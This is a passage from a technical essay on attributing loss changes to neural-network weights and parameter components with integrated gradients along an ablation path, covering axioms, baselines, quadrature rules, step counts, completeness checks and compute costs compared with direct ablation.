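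- Sensitivity: a variable that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Consistency under coordinate transformations: if we rotate the axes so that one of them points from the baseline to the actual values, that axis gets the whole attribution and the others get zero.

Bushnaq and his co-authors use Friedman's theorem on cost sharing to conclude that only path methods and weighted averages of them meet the first four requirements. They then sketch a proof that only the straight-line path also meets the fifth.

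The sketch uses a test function that is sensitive to detours. Let u measure progress along the straight line, from 0 to a final value U, and let v be the distance from that line. The function is

F = u · e^(−v²).

On the straight line v is zero throughout, and the direction along the line receives the whole change, U. Any other path leaves the line and returns to it. If every coordinate moves steadily toward its final value, u keeps increasing along the way, and integration by parts shows that the sideways directions together receive

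∫₀^U (1 − e^(−v²)) du.

This is positive for every path that leaves the line, so averaging several such paths can't cancel it. Only the straight line meets the fifth requirement, which is to give the sideways directions nothing.

The first step is the weak point, because Friedman's theorem holds for neural networks only with the extra condition on negative attributions that *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* supplied.

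Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive the straight-line path from other requirements, without rotating the axes. The main additional requirement in one of their proofs is proportionality, meaning that if a function depends only on the sum of its variables, each variable's share must be proportional to its size. The redundant pair is such a function, so with trained weights of 1 and 3 instead of 1 and 1, the shares would be 0.25 and 0.75, even though the network could still do without either weight. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more natural for investors splitting a return than for explaining a model. They also doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

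### What carries over to weights

The essay argues that attributions for activations should not depend on the choice of axes, because a hidden layer has no obviously correct set. But pruning deletes particular entries of the weight vector, so the axes matter for weights, and an attribution rule that depends on them isn't obviously wrong.

The argument is stronger for parameter components, because they can point in any direction in parameter space and the researcher chooses how to divide up the weights. Along the straight-line path, each component's share is the inner product of −P_c with the same average gradient. Splitting a component in two therefore divides its share between the two parts and doesn't change the other shares.

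Splitting one component into two can change another component's Shapley value, even though the network and the ablation stay the same. In the serial pair, each weight has a Shapley value of 0.5. If we treat w₁ as two components of size 0.5, the Shapley value of w₂ rises to 0.58, while its share on the straight line stays at 0.5. This stability is an advantage for parameter decomposition, where the number of components is often somewhat arbitrary.

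But a line is only guaranteed to stay straight under linear changes of coordinates. Suppose we store w₁ as the product of two numbers, both equal to 1, and scale both factors and w₂ to zero together. Each of the three gets a third of the loss effect, so w₁ now gets two thirds instead of half. The network still computes the same thing, but w₁ shrinks faster than w₂, so the path is curved in the original coordinates. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to functions of the same variables, and the loss now has three variables instead of two.

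### Is completeness worth requiring?

In the comments on *Interpretability*, one commenter rejected completeness altogether. The commenter saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline, doubted that anyone needs attributions that add up to the total, and thought no sensible method could achieve this. One of the essay's authors asked in reply whether the same skepticism applied to Shapley values, and argued that numbers without some such bound are hardly attributions at all, though the author was not particularly confident about this.

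*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on input attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A user who tries to infer from these attributions how a model's output would respond to changing one feature near a given example cannot in general do better than random guessing. Many pairs of models share the same attributions but behave completely differently near the example. Increasing a feature with a positive attribution therefore may not increase the output, and the output may still be sensitive to a feature with zero attribution.

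They see two causes. Completeness makes the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output at the example and at the baseline, but that sum has little to do with what happens when one feature changes. The baseline also brings in the model's behavior far from the example. They recommend running the model many times with the feature changed, which for weights means running the ablated network.

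Their theorem does not automatically apply to weights. It assumes a class of models that includes many piecewise linear functions of the inputs, whereas the architecture and the data limit how a network's loss can depend on its weights. But the serial and redundant pairs show that the same failure occurs in parameter space.

Completeness is useful for dividing up a joint loss change, because without it some of the change goes missing or gets counted twice. It doesn't help in deciding whether one component can be removed, and a researcher who relies on it for that may be misled. Game theory has both complete and incomplete attribution methods. Shapley values add up to the total, but Banzhaf values, which give equal weight to every coalition of players, generally do not. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution formulas, lists both.

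### Choosing the baseline

Different baselines correspond to different ablations, and they can change the shares even when the total stays the same. In the serial pair, halving w₁ while setting w₂ to zero still gives a total loss effect of 1, because the output is zero, but w₁'s share falls from 0.5 to 0.21 and w₂'s rises to 0.79.

Zero is the natural baseline for deleting a weight or a component. It is less obviously right for biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums. *Interpretability* leaves open whether their baseline should be zero or the average activation over a dataset. The average is a problem when attributions run from layer to layer, because the average activation of one layer is usually not what the network computes from the average activation of the layer before. Zero can have the same problem, since a sigmoid function returns 0.5 for an input of zero.

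This mismatch doesn't arise in parameter space, because the baseline is a single set of weights for the whole network and the loss there is well defined. A mean baseline is still possible. For example, we can fix a ReLU neuron at its average activation by setting its incoming weights to zero and its bias to that average. The integral then divides up the loss increase from fixing the neuron at its average, which is often smaller than the increase from setting its activation to zero.

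A second trained network can also serve as the baseline. *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sets three conditions for this network: it should lack the ability under study, its output should otherwise show the same content, and its weights should be close to those of the target network. The shares then add up to the difference in loss between the two networks. As on the training path, a weight that did not change has a share of zero, so the shares are useful for finding what changed during fine-tuning but are little help in finding what the network needs.

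### Rescaling a neuron

Consider a ReLU neuron with incoming weights and bias u and outgoing weights v. If we multiply u by a positive number p and v by q, the neuron's contribution to the next layer becomes

qv · ReLU(pu · x) = pq · v · ReLU(u · x),

where x is the neuron's input, with a constant 1 added for the bias. Only the product pq matters.

Doubling u and halving v therefore leaves the network's behavior unchanged. It also leaves the shares on the line to zero unchanged, as the previous section explained. This is an instance of what Sun and Sundararajan call scale invariance, which means that attributions should not depend on the units of the variables. If the baseline is another trained network, we have to rescale it the same way to keep the shares unchanged.

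Let M be the slope of the loss with respect to the product pq. The slope with respect to p is then qM, and the slope with respect to q is pM. When both groups shrink to zero together, p equals q at every point of the path, so the two groups receive equal credit. This is true for any neuron in any trained ReLU network, so we can't learn anything about what training did from the equal split.

Zeroing a neuron's outgoing weights, its incoming weights and bias, or all of them together changes the loss by the same amount. Zeroing only one of these two groups attributes the whole change to that group, so only the neuron's total is informative.

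In a ReLU network without biases, scaling all the weights in one layer by a positive factor scales the output by the same factor. If we shrink all the network's weights to zero together, every layer therefore receives the same total share, which is a tenth in a ten-layer network. These signed totals can't be used to rank the layers, although the shares within a layer can still differ.

### Networks that nobody trained

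The intermediate points on the path are networks that training never produced. In a 12-layer ReLU network without biases, reducing every weight to 80% of its trained value reduces the output to 7% of the original, and halving the trained weights reduces it to 1/4,096. A behavioral loss based on squared distance reaches 87% of its final value by the time the weights are at 80% of their trained values, so the shares depend mostly on the first fifth of the path. Networks with biases are harder to predict, because shrinking weights can switch neurons on and off in combinations that never occur in the trained network.

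Ablated networks are unusual as well. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, acknowledge that ablating connections risks pushing a network outside its normal range of operation, though they find that it seems to work in practice. But we at least want to know the ablated network's loss, while half-ablated networks are of no interest in themselves even though their gradients affect the shares.

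*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) tracks a model's output and gradients along the straight line from a black image to a photograph. Over the last 70% of the line, the output hardly changed, but the gradients with respect to the pixels remained large, so they could add noise to the attributions. The same could happen with weights if large positive and negative shares build up and cancel in the total.

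Keeping the two ends close together reduces the risk, which is one reason Xie and colleagues require it. They obtain the target network by fine-tuning the baseline. They also cite earlier work in which blending the weights of two networks produced a gradual transition between image effects, so networks on the line between two related ones can behave sensibly. Ablating weights to zero does not ensure that the two ends are close.

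## How many steps does the integral need?

A computer usually can't evaluate the integral exactly, so it averages the gradient at m points on the ablation path. In a small, smooth network, two well-placed points can give the exact answer. But if the loss changes abruptly near one end of the path, ten evenly spaced points can miss almost the whole effect.

As before, h(t) is the loss at point t on the path. Its slope h′(t) is the inner product of the gradient and the displacement Δ, and averaging h′ over the path gives the loss effect. Averaging one component's part of h′ gives that component's share of the effect, so the rules below apply to both shares and totals.

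### Where to put the points

The simplest rules divide the path into m equal segments and use one slope for each. A left sum uses the slope at the start of each segment, a right sum uses the slope at the end, and the midpoint rule uses the slope in the middle. The trapezoid rule averages the left and right sums. Instead of spacing the points equally, Gauss–Legendre quadrature chooses the points and their weights to integrate polynomials exactly up to the highest possible degree. The two-point version uses t = ½ ± √3/6, or about 0.21 and 0.79, with equal weights.

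| Rule | Gradients needed | Error for a smooth slope shrinks like | Exact if the slope is a polynomial of degree up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right sum | m | 1/m | 0 |
| Midpoint | m | 1/m² | 1 |
| Trapezoid | m + 1 | 1/m² | 1 |
| Gauss–Legendre | m | faster than any power of 1/m | 2m − 1 |

With m = 1, the left sum is h′(0) = gᵀΔ, which is the first-order Taylor estimate. More steps shrink the error of that estimate but tend to keep its direction. If the loss gets steeper all the way to the ablated weights, the slope at the start of each segment is the lowest in the segment, so the left sum is too low for every m. When m is large, its error is close to

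[h′(0) − h′(1)] / (2m).

*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for the right sum, which also holds for the left sum. If the gradient changes by at most K per unit of distance, the error is at most K‖Δ‖²/(2m). A path twice as long therefore needs four times as many steps for the same guarantee.

The midpoint rule does better because its errors cancel within each segment. If the slope rises steadily across a segment, the midpoint value is too high for the first half and too low for the second half by the same amount. An error remains only when the slope changes at an uneven rate. The University of Colorado's *Polynomial Interpolating Quadrature* derives an error bound that here becomes max|h‴|/(24m²), half the bound for the trapezoid rule.

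Whether a sum is a left or right sum depends on the direction of the path. Sundararajan and colleagues go from the baseline to the input and evaluate the gradient at the end of each segment, which gives a right sum. With one step, their formula reduces to the gradient at the input times the difference between the input and the baseline. On a path that starts at the trained weights, the corresponding points are at the start of each segment and give a left sum.

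### The two-weight network again

The network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows these error rates exactly. Suppose first that only w₁ goes from 1 to 0. The loss on the path is t² and its slope is 2t. The true effect is 1, while the left sum with m steps is 1 − 1/m, which gives 0.9 with 10 steps and 0.98 with 50. The right sum is too high by the same amount. The midpoint rule is exact even with a single point, because the slope is linear in t.

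If both weights go to zero together, the slope is 4s(1 − s²), where s = 1 − t. The true effect is still 1.

| Steps m | Left sum | Midpoint | Gauss–Legendre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.938 | 1.031 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.005 | 1 |

The midpoint error is 1/(2m²). The left sum's error is 1/m², which is unusually small for a left sum. The slope is zero at both ends of this path, so the leading term of the left sum's error vanishes and the left, right and trapezoid sums all agree. We can't count on this in general, because the loss is often still changing when the path reaches the ablated weights.

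### How complicated can the slope be?

Two Gauss–Legendre points are enough here because the slope is a cubic polynomial in t. For ReLU networks in general, the degree depends on how many layers the ablation changes.

When the input is fixed and only one layer's weights move, the values entering that layer stay the same and its weighted sums change linearly with t. The later layers have fixed weights, so the output is also linear in t until a ReLU switches on or off, which starts a new linear piece. If the ablation moves k layers, each contributes a factor that is linear in t, so the output on each piece is a polynomial of degree up to k.

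With a squared-error loss, the loss on a piece has degree up to 2k and its slope has degree up to 2k − 1. By the rule in the table, k Gauss–Legendre points integrate the slope exactly, so one moving layer needs one point and two need two. A separate path for a single weight needs the fewest points, and a shared path through every layer needs the most. A parameter component that spreads over many layers moves all of them, even on a separate path.

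More layers also concentrate the loss change in one part of the path. In the 12-layer ReLU network without biases from the previous section, most of the change happens in the first fifth of the path. Shrinking all the weights together multiplies each neuron's input by a positive factor, so no ReLU switches before the end. If we scale the behavioral loss so that the total effect is 1, the loss is (1 − s¹²)² when the weights are multiplied by s. Twelve Gauss–Legendre points give the exact integral. The midpoint rule is less accurate because most of its evenly spaced points fall where the slope is close to zero. It gives 0.01 with one point, 1.09 with 10 and 1.005 with 50.

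Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed a network around this idea in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs*. They attributed the network's outputs to its inputs, and replaced its ReLUs with functions that add a multiple of each value's square to the value. A network with L such blocks is a polynomial of degree up to 2^L in its inputs, so 2^(L−1) Gauss–Legendre points are enough. For their four-block network, eight points reduced the error in the total to the level of rounding error. On five datasets, the network's accuracy was at most one percentage point below an ordinary network's. But a researcher studying an existing network can't replace its activation functions, and the guarantee doesn't cover ReLUs, softmax or batch normalization.

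### Kinks, softmax and normalization

When a ReLU switches, the slope h′ usually jumps. If a jump of size J falls inside a segment, the midpoint rule can be off by as much as J/(2m), so the error may shrink only in proportion to 1/m. Gauss–Legendre quadrature also loses its advantage, because polynomials approximate jumps poorly.

Even a milder kink can make Gauss–Legendre quadrature inaccurate. In the redundant pair, which outputs min(1, w₁ + w₂), the slope of the loss is zero for the first half of the path and then climbs steadily. Two midpoints give the exact effect of 1, but two Gauss–Legendre points give 1.15. A single midpoint falls on the kink and gives 0.

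Averaging over a dataset helps, because the ReLUs switch at different places on the path for different examples. With the midpoint rule, a switch is about as likely to make the estimate too high as too low, so many of the errors cancel. A left sum always uses the slope from before the switch for the rest of the segment. If most of the jumps in slope are upward, most of its errors have the same sign, and averaging does not remove them.

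The softmax is smooth, but nearly all of the change can still happen in a short part of the path. In the earlier example, a weight of 7 kept a probability at 0.999, and ablating it lowered the probability by 0.499. A left sum estimates this drop as 0.006 with one step, 0.41 with 10 and 0.48 with 50, while a sum with four midpoints gives 0.499. But if the trained weight were 70, nearly the whole drop would happen in the last tenth of the path, and four midpoints would give 0.003. We would need about 40 midpoints to have four in that tenth.

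Layer normalization can be worse. It divides a layer's activations by their standard deviation, after adding a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero. If an ablation shrinks all the weights that feed such a layer, the normalization cancels the shrinking until the activations are tiny. If the variance starts at 1 and the constant is 10⁻⁵, a typical value, the normalized activations still have 95% of their original size when the ablation is 99% complete. A midpoint sum with ten steps captures less than 1% of the change in size, and a right sum with ten steps gives about 32 times the true change.

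This is an extreme case. In a transformer, the normalized vector usually also contains the outputs of many earlier layers, which keep its variance from collapsing when only one layer shrinks. After training, batch normalization doesn't have this problem because it divides by stored constants.

### Exact integration for inputs

If the weights stay fixed and the input moves along a line, a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear and its gradient is constant on each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) uses this to compute integrated gradients exactly. Its algorithm follows the line through the network one layer at a time and records every point where a neuron switches on or off. It evaluates the gradient once per piece and multiplies it by the length of the piece.

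They tested it on three image classifiers of increasing size, with lines from a black image to each test image. The lines had about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 linear pieces on average. Ordinary sums needed far fewer points to come within 5% of the exact attributions:

| Network | Linear pieces | Left sum | Right sum | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
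| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 points. The trapezoid rule did better on average, though for each network it did worse than the left and right sums on some images.

The same approach could work for weights if only one layer's weights change, since the output is again piecewise linear. With a squared-error loss, one gradient at the middle of each piece would be enough. But the switching points differ between examples, so the algorithm would have to run separately for each example.

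The exact method does not carry over when the weights of several layers change. The inputs to later neurons are then polynomials in t, so finding the switching points requires finding polynomial roots, and the gradient is no longer constant between those points. Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, add that layer normalization and attention are not piecewise linear, which rules out the exact method even for integrated gradients over inputs.

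### Step counts in practice

When attributing to inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the summed attributions within 5% of the true change in output. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. The *Integrated Gradients* documentation for Captum, a PyTorch attribution tool, lists five rules for approximating the integral and gives Gauss–Legendre as the default.

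*XU-RS* (2026) uses many more steps. It attributes a language model's outputs to its prompt by comparing the prompt with 128 reference points, and its final calculation uses 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. By contrast, *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) reports little improvement beyond about 32 steps on an image classifier. It scored heat maps on how well they picked out the important parts of an image, which requires a good ranking of the pixels but not accurate attributions.

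None of these numbers transfers directly to weights. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear in its input at any depth, but when the weights of many layers change together, the output follows polynomials of high degree. A step count that is high enough for one ablation may also be too low for another in the same network.

### Placing the points unevenly

Uneven spacing can reduce the number of steps needed if the slope changes mostly in one part of the path. As *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* points out, the spacing affects only the numerical error, because the integral along a given path does not depend on how quickly we move along it.

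Swain and Singhi chose their points in advance. They measured how quickly the gradient changed along the path for 200 images, then picked the points that minimized a bound on the left sum's error. The same points worked for other images because the gradient changed fastest soon after an image became bright enough for the network to recognize. With 16 points, the average relative error in the total fell from 71% to 40%. With 64 it fell from 17% to 12%, and with 128 it stayed at about 7%. They did not test whether midpoints or Gauss–Legendre points would have done as well.

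*Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) adapts the spacing to each image instead. It divides the path into intervals and uses smaller steps where the predicted probability changes a lot. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) tests a similar scheme and finds that it helps a modified version of integrated gradients but makes little difference to the ordinary method.

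Both ideas are easy to try on an ablation path, since a few forward passes show where the loss rises. But the shares can still change where the loss is flat, because two components can have large slopes of opposite sign that cancel. A scheme based only on the loss would put too few points there.

### Loss gradients along the training path

Lan and colleagues made the most detailed measurements for weights with their training-path method. They used the gradient of the loss on the whole training set to avoid noise from random batches. They first tried a left sum with one step per training update, which uses only the gradient at the start of the update.

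They then switched to Simpson's rule, which combines the gradients at the start, middle and end of an update with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. Like two Gauss–Legendre points, it is exact when the slope is a cubic polynomial. If the estimated loss change for an update was off by 0.001 or more, they split the update into smaller steps. They also kept the accumulated error at the end of training below 1%.

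Across nine combinations of network and training method, the left sum overestimated the total fall in loss by between 75% and 4,250%, while Simpson's rule was off by at most 0.27%. For a 20-layer image classifier trained with stochastic gradient descent, the error was 1,190% with the left sum and 0.03% with Simpson's rule. Lan and colleagues link the left sum's consistent overestimates to the upward curvature of the loss.

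These results show that a good rule can integrate loss gradients over weights very accurately, and that a left sum can be inaccurate even with thousands of short steps if its errors accumulate instead of cancelling. They don't establish how many steps an ablation needs, because the paths differ. A training path is made of short updates and zigzags. In the 20-layer classifier, a typical weight reversed direction about once every seven updates. An ablation path doesn't zigzag, but it covers the whole distance from the trained weights to zero, including regions that training never reached.

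### Checking the total

The completeness gap is the sum of the estimated attributions minus the measured loss change:

gap = Σᵢ Aᵢ − [L(θ′) − L(θ₀)].

The attributions should sum to the difference between the losses before and after ablation, with both losses computed on the same data as the gradients. For integrated gradients computed with Riemann sums, Feng, Yang and colleagues prove that any gap equals the numerical integration error in the sum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding steps if the gap is too large, and Captum can return the gap along with the attributions.

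The shares can be inaccurate even when the gap is small, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. In the earlier network that outputs w₁ − w₂, the true shares are −1 and 2. A left sum with 10 steps gives −0.9 and 1.8. The errors are 0.1 and −0.2, so the gap is −0.1, a third of the sum of their sizes. The gap is never larger than the sum of the sizes of the individual errors, but it can be much smaller, as Swain and Singhi point out about their own measurements.

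Sotoudeh and Thakur followed Sundararajan and colleagues' advice to use enough steps for the attributions to add up approximately to the change in output. On the three networks they tested, the attributions still differed from the exact ones by an average of 25%, 24% and 45%.

A percentage gap can also overstate the error. If large positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, their total is close to zero, and even a tiny error is a large percentage of it. Dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute attributions gives a fairer measure.

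A stricter check is to compute the gap separately for each example, so that errors on different examples can't cancel. Another is to increase the step count and see whether the individual shares change. One increase may not be enough, because Sotoudeh and Thakur found cases where 5 points happened to be very accurate while 4 or 6 were not. They counted a result as accurate only if it stayed within 5% of the exact value for up to five more points.

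### Step error and sampling noise

More steps cannot make up for too little data. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) gives an error bound for a related method applied to input features, with separate terms for random sampling and the midpoint rule. The sampling term shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of samples, while the step term shrinks as the inverse square of the number of steps. The samples there are random groups of input features, but the error from using a random sample of the data shrinks at the same rate.

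Suppose an ablation raises the loss by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 across examples. With 100 examples, the average has a standard error of 0.2. Ten midpoints gave an error of only 0.005 in the two-weight network. If the step error is similar here, more steps would barely improve the estimate. The completeness gap doesn't measure the sampling error, because the attributions and the measured loss change come from the same 100 examples.

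Drawing a new batch at each step uses more of the data for the same number of gradients, which usually reduces the sampling error. This doesn't bias the result on a fixed line, because the displacement doesn't depend on the batch. Zenke and colleagues had a harder problem because they integrated along the training path, where the noisy gradients also determined how the weights moved.

But the gap then mixes step error with noise, so we can't tell whether to add steps or data. One solution is to choose the step count on a fixed set of examples, where the gap comes only from step error, and then use new batches for the final estimate.

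## When is the integral cheaper than running the ablated network?

The integral saves computation only when many components share one path, and it then gives each component's share of the loss change from ablating them all together. For the effect of a single ablation, running the ablated network always takes less computation.

### Counting passes

One forward pass over the dataset is a convenient unit of compute. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, counts the arithmetic operations per weight for each token, the unit of input that a transformer processes. The forward pass takes two operations. The backward pass takes four, two to carry the gradient back through the layer and two to compute the gradient for the weight itself. A backward pass therefore takes about as much compute as two forward passes, and each step on the path, which needs both, takes about as much as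 three. EleutherAI, a research group, uses the same ratio for training transformers. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives backward-to-forward ratios from 1:1 to 3:1 depending on the layer and the batch size, so the thresholds below are approximate.

With C components and m steps, the costs are:

| Method | Forward passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each component alone | C | C individual effects |
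| Integrate along a separate path for each | 3mC | The same C effects, with numerical error |
| Integrate along one shared path | 3m | C shares of the joint effect |
| Ablate all components together | 1 | The joint effect |

Integrating along a separate path for each ablation is never worth the compute. Even with one step, it takes three times as much compute as running the ablated network, and by completeness the exact integral equals the change in loss that the ablated run gives directly.

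A shared path takes as much compute as individual ablations when the number of components C is three times the number of steps m. With 50 steps, that is 150 components. With 20 steps and 10,000 components, the shared path takes the compute of 60 forward passes, while the individual ablations take 10,000. Real decompositions can be this large. Bushnaq and colleagues split their 67-million-parameter language model into 38,912 small pieces, of which 9,972 still had a measurable role at the end of training.

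The integral's advantage can disappear when the question is narrower. The decomposition was pruned to 150 pieces to study why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". Ablating each piece separately takes 150 forward passes on one short sentence, the same compute as a 50-step path.

### The cheap option answers a different question

Even when the two methods take the same amount of compute, they measure different things, because shares include interactions between components. In another example from the same language model, two components help it to close an angle bracket. The probability of the correct bracket is 0.547 in the intact model. It falls to 0.158 without the first component, 0.243 without the second and 0.046 without both. If the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, the individual effects are 1.24 and 0.81, and the joint effect is 2.48. The shares must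 add up to 2.48, but the individual effects add up to only 2.05, so at least one share has to differ from the corresponding individual effect. Measuring the individual and joint effects takes four forward passes. A 20-step shared path would take as much compute as 60 forward passes and would not measure the individual effects.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches transformers for backup components, which take over when others fail, and no shared path provides the information this requires. It ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact network and once after removing a chosen set of primary components. For C candidates, this takes 2C + 2 forward evaluations and no backward pass. In the redundant pair min(1, w₁ + w₂), this procedure would show that w₂ is a backup for w₁, which w₂'s share doesn't reveal.

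If we do want each component's share of the joint effect, comparing the shared path with C individual ablations understates the path's advantage. A forward-only method can divide the joint effect by removing the components one after another and recording each increase in loss. This takes C passes, but the result depends on the order. For 10,000 components, averaging over 100 random orders to estimate Shapley values would take a million passes, while a 20-step path would take 60.

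### Is integrated gradients strictly slower?

A reader raised this question in the comments on *Interpretability*, the Apollo Research essay. The reply was that the integral is indeed slower for a single interaction, since ablation needs one forward pass and the integral needs a backward pass at every step. But the goal was to find the interactions between all pairs of features in two adjacent layers. With d features in each layer and m integration steps, the reply's count is d² forward passes for ablation and dm forward and backward passes for integrated gradients. In the units used here, the integral is equivalent to 3dm forward passes, which is fewer than d² when d is greater than 3m. With 768 features and 50 steps, the integral takes the equivalent of 115,200 forward passes, and ablation takes 589,824.

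The paper's count of d² forward passes assumes that the researcher cuts each connection separately and measures the effect on the loss. A researcher who only wants to see how the next layer's features change can zero one feature and measure the change in all d of them at once. Ablation then needs only d forward passes, so the integral is slower.

Ablation generally needs a forward pass for each component we remove, while gradients need a backward pass for each quantity we measure. Gradients therefore save the most computation when we ablate individual weights and measure a single loss, because there may be millions of weights to remove.

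### What the simple count leaves out

After the last step, the shared path also requires an inner product of the average gradient with each component. If a component has an entry for each of the network's N weights, each inner product takes about 2N operations, as many as running one token through the network. For 10,000 components, this is equivalent to running 10,000 tokens, which is negligible for a dataset of millions of tokens.

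The compute for the inner products matters more if we want shares for each example separately, because every example then needs its own gradient and its own C inner products. In a simple network that uses each weight once per example, an inner product takes as much compute as a forward pass. The inner products alone then take as much compute as ablating every component, so the shared path can't save compute. A transformer reuses its weights for every token, so on a 512-token text, 10,000 inner products take only about as much compute as 20 forward passes.

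Storing a separate gradient for each example also takes memory. A backward pass on a batch normally returns one gradient for the whole batch. Keeping one for each of 1,000 examples would take 268 gigabytes for a 67-million-parameter network, at four bytes per number. Ablation avoids this problem because a forward pass produces a separate loss for each example.

The components can take up even more memory. Braun and colleagues write that each of their components needs about as much memory as the whole network, so in the worst case the total grows with the square of the number of weights. Ten thousand components for the same network would fill 2.7 terabytes. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) calls learning such full-rank directions "extremely expensive" and uses low-rank ones instead. This use of memory doesn't favor either method, because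 running the ablated network requires the components too. Components that are single weights need no extra storage.

Running on several machines adds communication. *JAGG* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, points out that in distributed training the machines must exchange gradients on each backward pass, before the weights change. An ablation path is fixed in advance, so if every machine holds a full copy of the weights, each can add up its own gradients over all m steps and exchange only the final sum.

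### A shortcut for rank-one components

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reduces the memory each component needs by making it a rank-one matrix in a single layer. Such a matrix has the form UVᵀ, where U and V are vectors and the entry in row i and column j is UᵢVⱼ. For a 3,072 × 768 weight matrix, U and V together contain 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix contains about 2.4 million.

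The inner product with the gradient becomes simpler too. Let a be the vector that enters the layer, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's weighted sums. A backward pass computes δ anyway on its way to earlier layers. The gradient for the weight in row i and column j is δᵢaⱼ, so

Σᵢⱼ UᵢVⱼδᵢaⱼ = (U·δ)(V·a).

For example, take U = (2, 1), V = (1, 3), δ = (0.5, 1) and a = (4, 1). The shortcut gives 2 × 7 = 14. Multiplying the two full matrices entry by entry and summing the results gives 4 + 3 + 4 + 3 = 14.

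V·a measures how strongly the layer's input activates the component, and U·δ measures how strongly the loss responds to what the component adds to the layer's output. To get the component's share, we multiply the two at each token, sum over the tokens of each example, average over the examples and the m steps, and reverse the sign. We have to compute both a and δ in the partly ablated network at each step, since they change along the path.

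With this shortcut, we no longer need the gradient for each weight, which is half of the backward pass. A step then takes about as much computation as two forward passes instead of three, and the break-even point falls to C = 2m. But for the 3,072 × 768 matrix, the shortcut's dot products take more arithmetic than the weight gradient once the matrix has more than about 614 components. Above that number, the ordinary gradient is better if we need only an average over the dataset. The shortcut is most useful for shares of individual examples or tokens, because it avoids building a separate gradient matrix for each one.

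Bushnaq and colleagues use the same kind of product in their language model to trace how one rank-one piece influences another. They replace the loss with the second piece's activation and compute the gradient only at the original weights, so the result is a first-order estimate.

### Many outputs instead of one loss

Gradients lose much of their advantage when we want to know how a component affects every output of the network. Braun and colleagues compute the gradient of each output at the trained weights, take its inner product with the component, and combine the results as a root mean square. This requires one forward pass, plus one backward pass for each output. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, doing the same for D outputs at m points on a path would take the equivalent of m(1 + 2D) forward passes. For a language model with 50,277 possible next tokens and 20 steps, that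 is about two million. Ablating 10,000 components one at a time takes 10,000 forward passes and gives the change in every output.

One way around this is to integrate the behavioral loss, which combines the outputs into a single number. The cost is then 3m again.

*Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024) uses forward-mode differentiation, which works through the computation from beginning to end. One round gives the rate at which all outputs change as a single component shrinks. The components are whole diffusion models in an ensemble, so n models need n rounds. Each round takes at least as much compute as a forward pass, so the method saves compute when we reuse the n derivatives to predict the effects of many different combinations, but not when we only want to ablate each model once.

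Stochastic sources, a technique from particle physics, replace many backward passes with a few random ones. Suppose a component has attribution Aₒ for output o, and we need only the sum of the squares. We give each output a random sign φₒ, either +1 or −1, and run one backward pass on the signed sum of all the outputs. The component's inner product with this gradient is Σₒ φₒAₒ, and its square is

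(Σₒ φₒAₒ)² = Σₒ Aₒ² + Σₒ≠ₚ φₒφₚAₒAₚ.

The terms in the last sum are as likely to be added as subtracted, so they average to zero over many draws.

A single draw can be far off. With attributions of 3 and 4, the correct sum of squares is 25, but one draw gives either 49 or 1. If 1,000 examples all had these attributions and we made one draw for each, the average would typically be within about 3% of 25. On an ablation path, each example must keep the same signs at all m steps, because we square after integrating.

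Bushnaq and colleagues used stochastic sources to combine token positions in their work on the local interaction basis, a method for finding features in a network's activations. With R draws for a text of T tokens, the computation grows with RT instead of T². One draw per example was enough in their experiments, and they recommend using any extra computation on new examples, since each new example also has its own draw. But when they tried to combine a layer's features in the same way, the error was large even with as many draws as features.

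Braun and colleagues suggest stochastic sources as a future improvement to their method. This would be a harder test of them, because the method chooses the important components separately for each input and so can't average the noise over a dataset first.

### Choosing a method

| What we want to know | Method | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of one ablation, single or joint | Run the ablated network | 1 |
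| Individual effects, when C passes are affordable | Ablate each component | C |
| Individual effects, when C passes are too many | Score all components, then ablate a shortlist of K | 3 + K with one gradient, 3m + K with a shared path |
| Shares of a joint effect among many components | Use one shared path | 3m |
| Shares among about seven components or fewer | Ablate every combination and compute Shapley values | 2^C |

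The choice in the last row depends on preference as well as compute, since Shapley values can differ from the shares on a straight path. Shapley values for seven components require running 128 combinations, slightly fewer than the 150 passes for a 50-step path.

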